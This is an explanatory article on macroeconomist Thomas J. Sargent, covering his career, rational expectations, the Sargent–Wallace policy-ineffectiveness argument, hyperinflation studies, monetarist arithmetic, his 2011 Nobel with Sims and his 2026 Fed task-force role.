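# Thomas J. Sargent: his career, rational expectations, the 2011 Nobel Prize and his views on artificial intelligence

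## Education, university posts and present role

Thomas J. Sargent (born 1943) is an American macroeconomist. Macroeconomics is the study of a whole economy's total output, unemployment and general level of prices. Sargent helped lead the rational expectations revolution of the 1970s, which changed how economists think about government policy, and he shared the 2011 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with Christopher Sims. Economists cite him mostly for his argument that nobody can predict a policy's effects without saying how people will come to expect it, and for the statistical methods behind that argument. Writers on artificial intelligence cite him for the view, expressed in his later lectures, that AI is essentially statistics.

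Governments steer an economy in two main ways. Monetary policy is the central bank's control of interest rates and the money supply. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, or Fed, conducts it. Fiscal policy is the government's taxing, spending and borrowing. To predict the effects of a change in either, economists use a model, a set of equations that link quantities such as income, spending and prices. The equations contain parameters, numbers that cannot be determined from theory alone. For example, a very simple model might assume that households spend a fixed fraction of every extra dollar they earn. Economists need data to estimate whether that fraction is 0.6 or 0.9, and econometrics is the branch of statistics they use to do so.

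Sargent studied the problem that such a fraction may change. Suppose the government sends every household 1,000 dollars. A household that expects the same cheque every year can afford to spend nearly all of it, while one that sees it as a single windfall will probably save a good part. An economist who used spending data from a run of permanent tax cuts to forecast the effect of a one-off rebate would forecast too much spending, even if the data and arithmetic were correct. Econlib's *Thomas J. Sargent*, a short biography by the economist David Henderson, gives a monetary example of the same problem. If the Fed creates money whenever unemployment rises, people learn to expect the resulting inflation and ask for higher wages, and the policy fails to reduce unemployment.

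Sargent's remedy was the structural model, which specifies people's aims, constraints and information so that economists can use it to predict how people will respond to a new policy. Such a model needs an assumption about how people forecast. Rational expectations is the assumption that people in the model forecast using the probabilities the model generates.

### From Berkeley to New York

Sargent was born in Pasadena, California, and took a BA in 1964 at the University of California, Berkeley, where he won the University Medal as the most distinguished scholar in his class. In 1968 he completed a PhD at Harvard, where John R. Meyer was his adviser and Sims was a fellow student. His thesis, on the structure of interest rates, was already closely related to expectations, because the rate on a long loan depends on what lenders think short rates will do. If one-year loans pay 3 percent today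 and lenders expect them to pay 5 percent next year, a two-year loan has to pay about 4 percent a year (leaving aside any extra reward for risk), or lenders would do better to make two one-year loans in a row.

Before his first professorship, Sargent spent some time at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where John Muth had proposed rational expectations in a 1961 paper. He then served in the US Army in 1968 and 1969, as a first lieutenant and captain. He taught at the University of Pennsylvania in 1970–71, then moved to the University of Minnesota, where he stayed until 1987. That year he became a senior fellow of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. He was next at the University of Chicago until 1998, and then at Stanford University until 2002. In September 2002 he joined New York University (NYU) as the first William R. Berkley Professor of Economics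 and Business, a joint appointment of the economics department and the Stern School of Business. He also taught at Princeton in 2009.

Biographies disagree about two of these dates. The Minneapolis Fed's *Thomas J. Sargent* and Econlib both have him at Minnesota from 1971 and at Chicago from 1991, while NYU Stern's *Thomas J. Sargent* gives 1975 and 1992. He probably arrived in the earlier years. His papers for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis begin in August 1971, and Econlib has him advising the bank from that year. The later dates appear with the titles "professor of economics" and "David Rockefeller Professor", so they may well mark a promotion and a named chair.

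The Minneapolis Fed, one of the Federal Reserve System's twelve regional banks, mattered about as much to Sargent's career as the University of Minnesota did. He advised the bank until 1987, and it circulated early versions of much of his best-known work, including papers with Neil Wallace, a colleague at the university, and with Robert Lucas, the Chicago economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1995. In September and October 1981 alone, the bank put out six staff reports by Sargent and Lars Peter Hansen. His connection with the bank has outlasted every university post he has held since. It published his most recent paper, written with Ziyue Yang, in November 2025, when he was 82.

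The National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Sargent in 1983. Northwestern University gave him its Nemmers Prize in 1997. He has been president of the American Economic Association, the Econometric Society and the Society for Economic Dynamics.

### Students, textbooks and dynamic programming

Much of Sargent's influence has come through his students. Those from his Minnesota years include Hansen, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, Robert Litterman, Martin Eichenbaum and Albert Marcet. Later students include Ellen McGrattan, Monika Piazzesi, Mariacristina De Nardi, Laura Veldkamp and Greg Kaplan. Graduate students at Stanford and NYU also knew him for a long-running reading group.

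Many more economists came to know his work through *Recursive Macroeconomic Theory*, a doctoral textbook that he wrote with the Swedish economist Lars Ljungqvist and first published in 2000. "Recursive" refers to dynamic programming, a way of solving problems that involve a series of choices by working out the value of each situation that could arise.

An unemployed worker has two weeks in which to earn money and gets one job offer each week. Each offer is equally likely to pay 400 or 1,000 dollars a week. A job lasts until the end of the two weeks, and a worker without one receives 300 dollars a week in benefits. If this week's offer is 400 dollars, should the worker take it?

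The trick is to start with the second week, when there is nothing left to wait for. Both possible wages beat 300 dollars, so the worker will accept either one and earn 700 on average. In the first week, waiting brings 300 in benefits and then an average of 700, or 1,000 in all, while the job on offer pays 800 over the two weeks. The worker should therefore turn it down, and by the same comparison should accept any wage above 500.

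If benefits were 50 dollars, waiting would be worth only 750 and the worker would take the job instead. The worker would also take the job if benefits stayed at 300 but he or she heard that the good jobs had gone and next week's offer would certainly be 400, because waiting would then be worth 700. In this second case the current offer and the benefit are the same as before, and only the worker's belief about next week changes the decision.

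Ljungqvist and Sargent used much larger versions of this problem to study European unemployment, which was lower than American unemployment in the 1950s and 1960s and then higher for some 25 years after 1980. Generous benefits alone cannot explain the reversal, since Europe had them in both periods. Ljungqvist and Sargent argue that from the 1980s on, workers who lost a job were more likely to lose the value of their skills too. Generous, long-lasting benefits then made poor job offers easier to refuse, and the longer people waited, the less employable they became. After the financial crisis, the US government extended benefits to 99 weeks in many states. Sargent said in a 2010 interview, quoted by Econlib, that this "fills me with dread". The US did not develop lasting high unemployment as Europe had. Congress let the extensions lapse at the end of 2013, and unemployment fell below 4 percent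 in 2018. But this is a poor test of the theory, which concerns benefits that stay in place for decades.

With more than two periods the backward step simply repeats, and one equation covers every step:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation (the offer in hand), a is a choice, r is the immediate reward from that choice, and P is the probability of each situation s′ that may come next. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the weight given today to a reward one period later, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. Economists call this the Bellman equation, after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a situation is the highest available sum of today's reward and the discounted average value of tomorrow's situation.

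If the problem has no last period, one can't work backward from the end. One can instead guess any values for v, put them into the right-hand side to get new values, and repeat. As long as rewards are bounded, each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most β, so the guesses converge to the one correct answer from any starting point. With β at 0.95, ninety passes, which a computer can do very quickly, bring the error below a hundredth of its original size.

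That is one reason Sargent's later teaching includes so much programming. With the economist John Stachurski he built QuantEcon, a non-profit project dating from 2016 that provides free lectures and open-source code for economics. They also wrote a two-volume treatise, *Dynamic Programming*. The first volume covers problems with a finite number of situations, where v is a list of numbers. The second covers more general problems, such as those in which wealth can be any positive amount.

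P is the part of the equation that matters most for the rest of Sargent's work. The worker in the example knew the odds of a good offer, but real workers have to estimate them, and so does the government that sets the benefits. Rational expectations makes the strong assumption that everybody has the right P, and Sargent spent much of his later career studying what happens without that assumption.

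### Posts since 2024

Sargent is now the Rowan Distinguished Professor of Finance at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania. He also taught at the university in 1970. Wharton's *Thomas Sargent* lists his research interests as time series econometrics (the statistics of data recorded over time), macro-finance and monetary economics. He teaches Foundations of Stats and Info, a capstone course for doctoral and advanced master's students on turning economic theory into computation.

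The date of the move is uncertain because Wharton gives no start date. NYU Stern still listed him in the Berkley chair in May 2026, and the Federal Reserve (2026) described him as a professor at NYU in an announcement of 9 July. The summer of 2026 is a reasonable guess, though faculty pages can be months out of date, and it is unclear whether he keeps any tie to NYU. The biographies that mention his Hoover fellowship list it as current. Sargent also directs the Sargent Institute of Quantitative Economics and Finance at Peking University's HSBC Business School in Shenzhen.

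In August 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, to work on the border between fiscal and monetary policy. Econlib nonetheless calls him "quite ecumenical". It notes that in 2010 he praised two left-wing economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Jeffrey Sachs, for using a rational expectations calculation to show that an Obama administration plan to buy bad bank assets would give a large sum of public money to the owners.

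In July 2026, Sargent became a leader of the Federal Reserve's task force on inflation frameworks, alongside Greg Mankiw of Harvard and William White, a former economic adviser at the Bank for International Settlements. It is one of five task forces that Kevin Warsh, who had become Fed chairman in May, set up to review how the Fed works, each with three outside leaders and support from Fed staff. The Fed asked the three leaders to "revisit how the Federal Reserve understands and responds to the drivers of inflation". Their findings go to the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates and is free to ignore them.

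Warsh had described the group's job more fully three weeks earlier, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). The group is to ask what drives inflation, what responsibility the Fed has for it and, in part, how to measure it. Warsh ruled out reviewing the 2 percent annual target until the Fed had shown it could meet it. Inflation had by then been above the target for more than five years. *Les cinq travaux de Warsh*, a commentary from the French research institute OFCE, takes the group's broad remit as a sign that Warsh thinks economists misunderstand American inflation.

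The three leaders have different views on inflation. According to Reuters, White has published a critique of inflation targeting, while Mankiw would let a central bank declare victory once inflation rounds to 2 percent. Sargent has argued that when a government runs deficits, raising interest rates to fight inflation now can produce more of it later. He has also attributed the Fed's late response to inflation in 2022 partly to doubt about how tight the labour market was and to fear that higher rates would do too much harm.

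Sargent may also disagree with the chairman about policy rules. Much of Sargent's work treats monetary policy as a policy rule, a formula by which a government or central bank responds to the state of the economy, since people can form sensible expectations only about systematic behaviour. Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, a speech of 28 August, declined to commit to any such formula, arguing that economists do not yet know enough to rely on one. He also promised work on "more robust rules" in the speech, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

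In June, Warsh hoped that most of the task forces would finish by the end of the year. In August, he called early conversations with their leaders encouraging, and said the recommendations would come later and would not affect current decisions on interest rates. On 3 November, OFCE still described the conclusions as forthcoming, and no findings from the inflation group had surfaced by early December.

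## Rational expectations and the dispute over economic policy

The economists who advised the US government in the 1960s used large Keynesian models, built on John Maynard Keynes's idea that total spending determines output and employment in the short run. These models included people's expectations. For example, the wages that workers asked for depended on the inflation they expected. The modellers estimated expected inflation as a weighted average of past inflation, and they kept the same weights even when government policy changed.

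Inflation and unemployment had tended to move in opposite directions, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. If people forecast only from the past, a government can increase employment by raising inflation above what they expect. In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, a paper for a June 1978 conference, Lucas and Sargent recalled that the models of the late 1960s predicted lasting unemployment of 4 percent at 4 percent inflation, and that many economists urged the government to accept that tradeoff. In a 1977 article quoted by Econlib, Sargent wrote that "instead of 4-4, in the mid-1970s we got 9-9".

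John Muth had published an alternative, rational expectations, in 1961. It fits farming well, because farmers have to decide how much to plant months before they know the price. Suppose that buyers will take 100 tons of a crop, less one ton for every dollar of the price, and that farmers plant one ton for every dollar they expect to get. If they expect last year's price of 60 dollars, they plant 60 tons, which sell for only 40 dollars. The next year they expect 40 dollars, plant 40 tons and get 60 dollars, and the cycle repeats forever. A farmer who noticed the pattern could make money by planting more when the others planted less. Farmers get the price they expect only if they expect 50 dollars, and under Muth's hypothesis that is what the farmers in the model expect. When the weather is uncertain they will still make mistakes, but the mistakes will average out to zero.

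Robert Lucas applied the idea to macroeconomics in 1972. In Lucas's theory, producers see the price of their own goods before other prices. When all prices rise together, they partly mistake this for a rise in what their own goods are worth, and they produce more. Extra money therefore raises output only while it surprises people. Sargent and Neil Wallace then asked what a central bank could still do in such an economy.

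### The Sargent–Wallace argument

A small version of their argument, which they published in 1975 and 1976, needs three equations. Every quantity is a percentage deviation from its normal level:

y = a(p − Ep) + u

p = m − y

m = g + e

Here y is output, p is the price level and Ep is the price level people expected. The number a measures how strongly producers respond to a price surprise, and u is a random disturbance to production, such as a bad harvest. The second equation means that a given amount of money, m, can buy more goods at lower prices or fewer at higher prices. Money consists of g, which the central bank's policy rule prescribes and everyone can work out, and a surprise, e.

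People with rational expectations know the equations and g, and their best guess for both e and u is zero. They can't expect prices to differ from what they expect, so they expect normal output, and the second equation then gives Ep = g. The price surprise is therefore p − Ep = (g + e − y) − g = e − y. Putting that into the first equation gives

y = (a·e + u) / (1 + a)

and g has dropped out. The central bank can choose any rule it likes, including one that prints money in every slump, and output will behave in the same way.

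If *a* equals 1, a surprise 2 percent rise in the money supply raises output and prices by 1 percent each. If the bank announces the rise beforehand, prices go up by 2 percent and output does not change. Under the older assumption that people expect last period's price, even the announced rise lifts output by 1 percent. If the bank then adds another 1 percent to the money supply every period, prices rise by 1 percent each period, people always expect too low a price, and output stays 1 percent higher forever. The promise of 4-4 depended on people continuing to make this kind of mistake.

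This is the policy-ineffectiveness proposition, and it depends on more than rational expectations. It fails if the central bank learns of the disturbance u before anyone else and can act on it. If u is −2 percent, a surprise 2 percent rise in money cancels it exactly. Lucas and Sargent accepted this exception in principle but thought it rarely applied, because a bank with such news could publish it. They also complained that supporters and critics alike had turned the proposition into the claim that economic policy has no effect. By their account, Sargent and Wallace had taken the model that economists used to justify an active monetary policy, changed only the assumption about expectations, and found that the justification disappeared.

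In June 2026 Sargent told students in Shenzhen that rational expectations is an assumption about the agents inside a model and was never meant to describe human psychology, according to Peking University HSBC Business School's *Thomas Sargent on Rational Expectations, AI, and the Future of Learning* (2026). He has given much the same answer for fifty years to the obvious objection that people rarely solve equations before decisions such as asking for a pay rise. The people in a model act on one set of probabilities, and their actions together produce another. Muth's equilibrium is the case where the two sets match. Sargent called this a "communism" of models, because everybody shares the same one.

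He said the advantage is discipline, because an economist who is free to choose people's mistakes can get almost any result. Such an economist also has to face the question "If you are so smart, why aren't you rich?", since someone who believed that farmers really behave as in the 60-and-40-dollar example could make a fortune trading their crop.

This is a good reason to build models that way but a weaker reason to act on them, because the claim that an announced increase in the money supply raises only prices holds only if real people's forecasts are roughly right on average. When a student asked whether rational expectations can predict behaviour, Sargent said that it sometimes works pretty well.

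### Contracts and the Keynesian reply

The most damaging criticism came from economists who accepted rational expectations. Stanley Fischer showed in 1977 that a known policy rule can still affect output if wages stay fixed for longer than the central bank takes to act.

To see how, add a disturbance v to spending, so that p = m + v − y, and keep a at 1. Suppose households unexpectedly cut their spending by 2 percent and keep it there for two years. In the first year output falls by 1 percent. If all wages are renewed after that year, workers and firms allow for the weaker spending, prices fall by 2 percent, and output returns to normal whatever the central bank does. But if wages are fixed for two years, they still reflect the old forecast of prices, and output stays 1 percent down. Suppose instead that the bank follows a published rule of increasing the money supply to replace lost spending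 a year later. It raises money by 2 percent in the second year, and output returns to normal. This works even though everyone knew the rule when they signed their contracts, because no one knew then that spending was going to fall.

John Taylor, first with Edmund Phelps and then alone, studied what happens when different groups set wages at different times. Each group considers the wages others have already agreed to, so the effects of a disturbance can outlast any single contract. In *Edmund S. Phelps and Modern Macroeconomics*, Aghion, Frydman and colleagues (2001) credit Phelps as well as Taylor with working out how these staggered wages affect unemployment and efforts to reduce inflation.

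Lucas and Sargent replied that contracts are also choices. Firms and unions in high-inflation countries sign different contracts from those in low-inflation ones, so an economist can't assume that contracts will stay the same when policy changes. This applies Sargent's usual argument to contracts, and it is correct on that point. But they also guessed that a theory of contracts was unlikely to change the main conclusions about policy, and most of the profession came to disagree.

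Their 1978 paper was a much broader attack. They called the faults of Keynesian models "fatal" and the 1970s "econometric failure on a grand scale", because a decade of inflationary policy had brought the highest unemployment since the 1930s. They admitted they had no full-sized model to offer instead. Benjamin Friedman of Harvard, who discussed the paper at the conference, thought the contrast between the two schools was a caricature. He read out a passage about firms that maximise profits and households that maximise satisfaction. It sounded like the new school but came from a 1950 book by Lawrence Klein, a founder of Keynesian model-building.

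Friedman also found an arbitrary assumption at the centre of Lucas's theory. Lucas and Sargent's argument holds only if people learn their selling prices before their costs, and Friedman saw no evidence that they do. A cobbler who sees shoe prices rise before leather prices will make more shoes, but one who hears about leather first will make fewer, and inflation then lowers output.

Other Keynesians doubted that brief confusion about prices could explain slumps that last for years. Franco Modigliani joked that on this theory the 1930s were "a severe attack of contagious laziness". Lucas and Sargent reasonably replied that a short surprise can have long effects if firms adjust their workforce and machinery slowly. Their reply did not settle whether the surprises were large enough to cause a depression.

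Robert Solow, who summed up the conference, compared Lucas and Sargent's language to that of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's combative vice-president. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which reprints part of the speech, argues that the old models continued to track the economy usefully after minor changes and did not miss badly again until after 2009. That is a reasonable defence of the models as forecasting tools, but Lucas and Sargent had already granted that the models forecast well over short periods. Their main complaint was about using them to choose policies.

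### How four hyperinflations ended

Statistics from ordinary times could not settle the argument. Robert Barro found that US unemployment responded only to unexpected money growth, as the new theory predicted. But he had to estimate the unexpected part himself, using a formula that based people's expectations on past money growth, federal spending and unemployment. Friedman pointed out that a different treatment of wartime spending changed the result. Sargent had proved in 1976 that the two theories can fit the same data equally well as long as policy follows one unchanging pattern, so telling them apart requires a case where the policy rule itself changed.

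Around 1982, a widely cited estimate held that each percentage point cut from American inflation would cost 220 billion dollars of output, nearly 9 percent of the annual total. It rested on the idea that inflation has a momentum of its own. Sargent thought the momentum came from the government. In his view, people expected inflation because they expected deficits and money creation to continue. If so, a believable change in the whole system of taxing, spending and money creation should end inflation quickly and with little lost output. *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent, 1982) found such cases in Europe after the First World War.

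The study compares prices, budgets, money and employment before and after the turning point in each country. The figures below come from Sargent's tables.

| Country | Rise in prices | Inflation stopped | Jobs and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | about 200-fold from January 1921 | September 1922 | People on unemployment benefit: 83,000 in December 1922, 167,000 in March 1923, 76,000 in November 1923 |
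| Hungary | about 260-fold from January 1922 | March 1924 | No unemployment figures from before the end |
| Poland | about 4,100-fold from January 1922 | January 1924 | Unemployed: 68,000 in December 1923, 159,000 a year later |
| Germany | about 34-billion-fold from January 1922 | November 1923 | Index of output per person: 86 in 1922, 54 in 1923, 77 in 1924, 90 in 1925 |

All four governments had been printing money to cover huge deficits. Each then set up a new bank of issue with strict legal limits on lending to the government, and moved quickly towards a balanced budget. Germany cut the number of government employees by a quarter.

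Austria gives the best evidence that expectations mattered. Its currency stopped falling in late August 1922, when the League of Nations took up the country's finances in earnest, while the presses were still printing money to cover the deficit. Over the next two years or so, the quantity of banknotes grew more than sixfold, but prices barely moved. Sargent argued that this was because gold, foreign currency, sound commercial loans and future taxes now backed the notes. Czechoslovakia, which had kept its budget under control from the start, avoided hyperinflation.

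Later historians have accepted that the inflations ended quickly but disputed how much economic harm this did. *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy* (Wicker, 1986) constructs monthly unemployment rates that peak at 7 percent in Austria, at least 12 percent in Hungary and nearly 13 percent in Poland. *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* (James, 2024) likewise finds substantial recession and unemployment. *Stopping Hyperinflations Past and Present* (Dornbusch and Fischer, 1986) finds that governments cut their deficits sharply in every case studied but did not always eliminate them. Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, objects that the four inflations were really one, which would make them fewer than four independent experiments.

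Even 13 percent unemployment is a small rise for each point of inflation removed when prices have risen thousands of times over. But Fischer's theory also predicts this. When money loses half its value in a month, nobody signs a two-year wage contract, so there are few old contracts to cause trouble when inflation stops. The hyperinflations are good evidence that budgets and beliefs can end an inflation almost overnight, but they reveal little about a country with 10 percent inflation and long contracts.

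The United States soon provided such a test when the Fed under Paul Volcker tightened policy sharply from October 1979. Consumer price inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983, while unemployment rose from about 6 percent to 10.8 percent at the end of 1982. If 6 percent was the normal rate, the excess unemployment from 1982 to 1985 adds up to about ten percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb that each point of unemployment lowers output by 2 percent, the total loss was about 20 percent of a year's output, or 2 to 3 percent for each point of inflation reduced. That loss was substantial, but it was about a third or less of what the momentum estimate implied.

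Sargent's theory can explain the pain. It predicts that inflation can end with little pain only if people believe the policy has changed, and the growing federal deficits of those years could have given them reason to doubt it. This explanation may well be partly right. But if the only evidence that people doubted a policy is that it was painful, nothing could prove the theory wrong, so testing it requires separate evidence of what they believed.

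### Unpleasant monetarist arithmetic

Sargent and Wallace's other famous paper, *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (1981), also dealt with the link between deficits and inflation. Milton Friedman, the leading monetarist, taught that a central bank can control inflation but cannot permanently control output or unemployment. Sargent and Wallace argued that it may not be able to control inflation permanently either, even in an economy that works as monetarists believe.

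Suppose a government's debt equals 50 percent of a year's output. It pays 5 percent interest after inflation, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and the government's spending, excluding interest, exceeds its tax revenue by 1 percent of output. If it borrows to cover both this deficit and the interest, its debt next year is 50 × 1.05/1.02 + 1, or about 52.5 percent of output. The debt reaches 78 percent after ten years and 116 percent after twenty. At some point lenders will refuse to hold more of it, and if the government still won't raise taxes or cut spending, the central bank has to create money to cover the gap.

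Suppose that people always hold money worth 20 percent of a year's output. If the bank starts covering the gap at once, it must raise about 2.5 percent of output a year from new money, which means inflation of about 12 percent. If it creates no money for ten years, prices fall slightly during that time, but the larger debt then requires 3.3 percent of output a year and inflation of about 17 percent. Tight money now therefore leads to higher inflation later. The result can be even worse if people who see the inflation coming hold less money straight away, which pushes prices up today. Sargent and Wallace gave a "spectacular" example of this, and *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* (Werning, 2024) offers a version that strengthens their conclusions.

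The result depends on whether the treasury or the central bank gives in first. Willem Buiter's *Comment on T. J. Sargent and N. Wallace* describes the treasury in their model as the leader and the central bank as the follower. If the central bank could refuse for ever to create money to cover deficits, the treasury would have to balance its books. The banking laws of the 1920s were meant to give central banks that power.

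The arithmetic also depends on an interest rate above the growth rate. At 1 percent interest, the same government's debt would level off at about 102 percent of output, and the government would not need to create money if lenders were willing to hold that much debt. For much of the 2010s, US interest rates were below the growth rate, and large deficits coincided with low inflation. David Andolfatto's *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* (2021) uses a model that allows for such periods and still finds that an attempt to lower inflation can backfire when the treasury will not adjust.

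### Where the dispute went

Neither side won outright. As Cochrane (2014), in *Lucas and Sargent revisited*, puts it, the "new-Keynesian" school added slow-moving prices to all the other ingredients that Lucas and Sargent had proposed. In these models, a firm can change its price only now and then, so it sets the price with future costs in mind. Inflation today then depends on the inflation people expect tomorrow:

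π = β·Eπ′ + κ·y

Here π is inflation this period, Eπ′ is the inflation people now expect for next period, y is again output relative to normal, β is a number just below 1, and κ is larger when firms change their prices more often. In this model, even a known policy rule affects output, because firms can't all respond to it at once. The central bank can also lower inflation this year if it convinces people that inflation will be lower next year.

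One of Sargent's conclusions still holds in the simplest version: a fully believed cut in inflation does almost no economic harm. This fits 1979–82 badly, so many modellers let some prices follow past inflation, as Martin Eichenbaum, a former student of Sargent's, did with two co-authors in 2005. This restores a little of the backward-looking behaviour that Lucas and Sargent had rejected.

In October 2026 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded a Nobel to Robert Hall of Stanford and Michael Woodford of Columbia for this line of work (*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026*). Xinhua's *Why the 2026 Nobel Prize in Economics honors scholars tackling economic shocks* (2026) quotes a prize committee member as saying that Hall studied consumption, while Woodford studied how firms set prices and put the pieces together. Hall had been on both sides of the old dispute. In 1978 Lucas and Sargent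 listed him with Fischer, Phelps and Taylor among those whose contract models gave policy a role. That same year he published a pure rational expectations result. If households already plan with everything they know about their future income, only news can change their spending, so nobody can predict the changes.

The economists Francesco Lamperti and Andrea Roventini attack the award in *A Nobel Prize for Being Wrong* (Jacobin, 2026). They cite evidence from 1989 that a considerable share of consumers spend what they currently earn, and they object to models that represent millions of different households as a single far-sighted one. They also blame such models for false confidence before the 2008 financial crisis.

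The evidence on spending is strong, and it matters for policy because a tax rebate raises spending much more among people who live from one pay cheque to the next. Many newer models allow for this. Greg Kaplan, another of Sargent's former students, helped build a well-known one in which rich and poor households respond differently to interest rates. That model and most others like it still assume rational expectations. The complaint about 2008 is harder to answer, because most of the models that central banks used before the crisis had no banks that could fail.

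## The 2011 Nobel Prize and the question of how people know the model

Disputes like these are hard to settle because policy and the economy influence each other. Central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together. Someone who looked only at the figures might conclude that high rates cause inflation. Sargent and Christopher Sims each found a way to deal with this problem, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2011) gave them the Nobel Prize "for their empirical research on cause and effect in the macroeconomy".

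*Empirical Macroeconomics* (2011), the longer account by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' prize committee, matches each laureate's method to a kind of policy change. Sargent's method suits lasting changes in a policy rule, while Sims's suits temporary surprises under an unchanged rule, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates.

### Estimating a structural model

Suppose a firm has to hire workers one quarter before it needs them. Measure sales and the workforce as percentage deviations from normal, and suppose that sales follow this pattern:

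next quarter's sales = 0.6 × this quarter's + 0.3 × last quarter's + a surprise

The firm raises its workforce by b percent for every 1 percent of extra sales it expects. If it has rational expectations, it forecasts with the equation above, so

workforce = 0.6b × this quarter's sales + 0.3b × last quarter's sales

An economist can't observe b or the firm's expectations, but can estimate the two coefficients in each equation from past data. Under the theory, these four numbers depend on only three unknowns, b and the two forecasting coefficients. If the workforce coefficients are 0.30 and 0.15, b must be 0.5. If they are 0.30 and 0.30, no value of b fits and the economist should reject the theory. Economists call this kind of link between equations a cross-equation restriction.

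Now suppose the government starts to counter slumps promptly, so that only 0.2 of any change in sales carries over to the next quarter. The firm's costs haven't changed, so b is still 0.5, but the coefficient on this quarter's sales in the workforce equation falls to 0.1. After a 10 percent fall in sales, the firm cuts its workforce by 1 percent. An economist using the old workforce equation would have predicted a 3 percent cut.

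Real firms look many quarters ahead because hiring and dismissing people is expensive, and this makes the restrictions complicated. Hansen and Sargent (1979) derived a convenient formula for them in *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, published in a journal in 1980. The economist can then search for the parameters that make the observed data most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the committee's example, a model of inflation, output and the interest rate, 11 unknown parameters have to account for 15 estimated numbers.

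Models that make such exact predictions are easy to reject, and the tests rejected many of them. Sargent told Evans and Honkapohja (2005), in *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent*, that after about five years of testing, Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott both complained that the tests were "rejecting too many good models". Many economists turned to calibration, which usually means taking parameters from earlier studies and checking whether the model reproduces a few chosen features of the data. Sargent thought this was sensible while the models were new, but pointed out that the borrowed parameters often came from studies whose assumptions contradicted the model.

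Economists kept models that had failed their tests, which raises the question of what the tests were for. Sargent's answer was that a failed test counts against one fully specified model, not the wider class. That is true, but it also means that the early tests gave rational expectations little positive support. Maximum likelihood came back into use in the 2000s, when computers were faster and economists had built models with enough kinds of disturbance to fit the data well.

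### Sims and "incredible" restrictions

Sims doubted that economists knew enough to impose such restrictions at all. To separate supply from demand, they look for something that affects only one of the two. A frost in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee and presumably doesn't change Americans' taste for it, so economists should be able to use the frost to measure how buyers respond to a higher price. But Sims pointed out in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) that Americans who read about the frost may stock up before the price rises, in which case the frost affects demand as well.

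The same is true of almost anything that helps people to forecast, so economists can rarely justify leaving a variable out of an equation. Yet the large Keynesian models left most variables out of each equation. One model treated over 90 variables as determined outside it, but most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Sims called the claim to have identified cause and effect in this way "incredible".

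Rational expectations can solve this problem, because it allows the frost to affect demand only through the best forecast of the price. Sims accepted this but thought the assumption created a worse problem. If the hiring firm's sales were completely unpredictable every quarter, it would always expect normal sales and never change its workforce, and economists could not estimate b from any amount of data. In less extreme cases, whether they can estimate b depends on how many past quarters help to predict sales, which economic theory seldom specifies.

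Sims proposed starting from a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts each of several variables from past values of all of them. His first examples used six quarterly series for the United States and Germany: money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices.

The surprises are part of a VAR's forecast errors. Suppose output turns out 1 percent higher than forecast and the interest rate 0.8 points higher. If the rate is usually 0.5 points above forecast when output is 1 percent above, then 0.5 is the central bank's normal reaction and the other 0.3 is a policy surprise. The economist can then use the VAR to trace what happens to output and prices after a surprise of that size. This requires one causal assumption, that output doesn't respond to the interest rate within the same quarter.

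The committee reproduces results from a 1999 study of this type by Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans. An unexpected rise of about 0.7 points in the Fed's interest rate fades over six quarters. Output falls gradually and then recovers, while prices barely move for a year before they decline. This delay is hard to reconcile with Lucas's theory, in which unexpected changes in the money supply move prices at once, and it supports the Keynesian view that many prices change slowly.

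### The two sides reply

Critics objected that Sims had introduced restrictions of his own. If output does respond to interest rates within the quarter, the 0.3 points in the example are not purely a policy surprise. In his 1986 article *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, Sims replied that any model used for decisions needs some such assumptions, and that a VAR at least lets economists measure how uncertain their assumptions are.

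Sargent objected that the coefficients in a VAR depend on the policy rule. In *Interpreting Economic Time Series* (Sargent, 1980), he argued that people's constraints include the way taxes and prices change over time, so people will make different choices when that pattern changes. The hiring firm, for example, made different choices when the government began to counter slumps.

Sims agreed that choosing between policy rules requires a model of expectations, but thought governments rarely make such choices. More often, they must decide what to do this quarter to achieve a familiar aim, such as stable prices, and past data are a good guide to that decision.

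Sargent took this seriously. An economist who recommends a better rule has to assume that past governments, unlike everyone else in the model, were not already doing their best. Sargent discussed this in a 1984 paper, and his ally Lucas wrote to him, "With friends like you, Chris doesn't need enemies." Sargent (2008) tells the story in *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association. He describes the address as part of a long conversation with Sims.

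The two methods turned out to complement each other. Solving a structural model like the committee's produces a VAR whose coefficients are restricted by the theory. Economists now routinely judge structural models by whether they reproduce the patterns found using VARs.

Sargent's Nobel lecture, "United States Then, Europe Now", was about a lasting change of policy. Under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s, the US Congress had war debts but no power to tax, and its bonds sold for a fraction of face value. The Constitution gave Congress that power, and in 1790 the federal government also took over the states' war debts. The bonds rose because lenders now expected taxes to pay for them.

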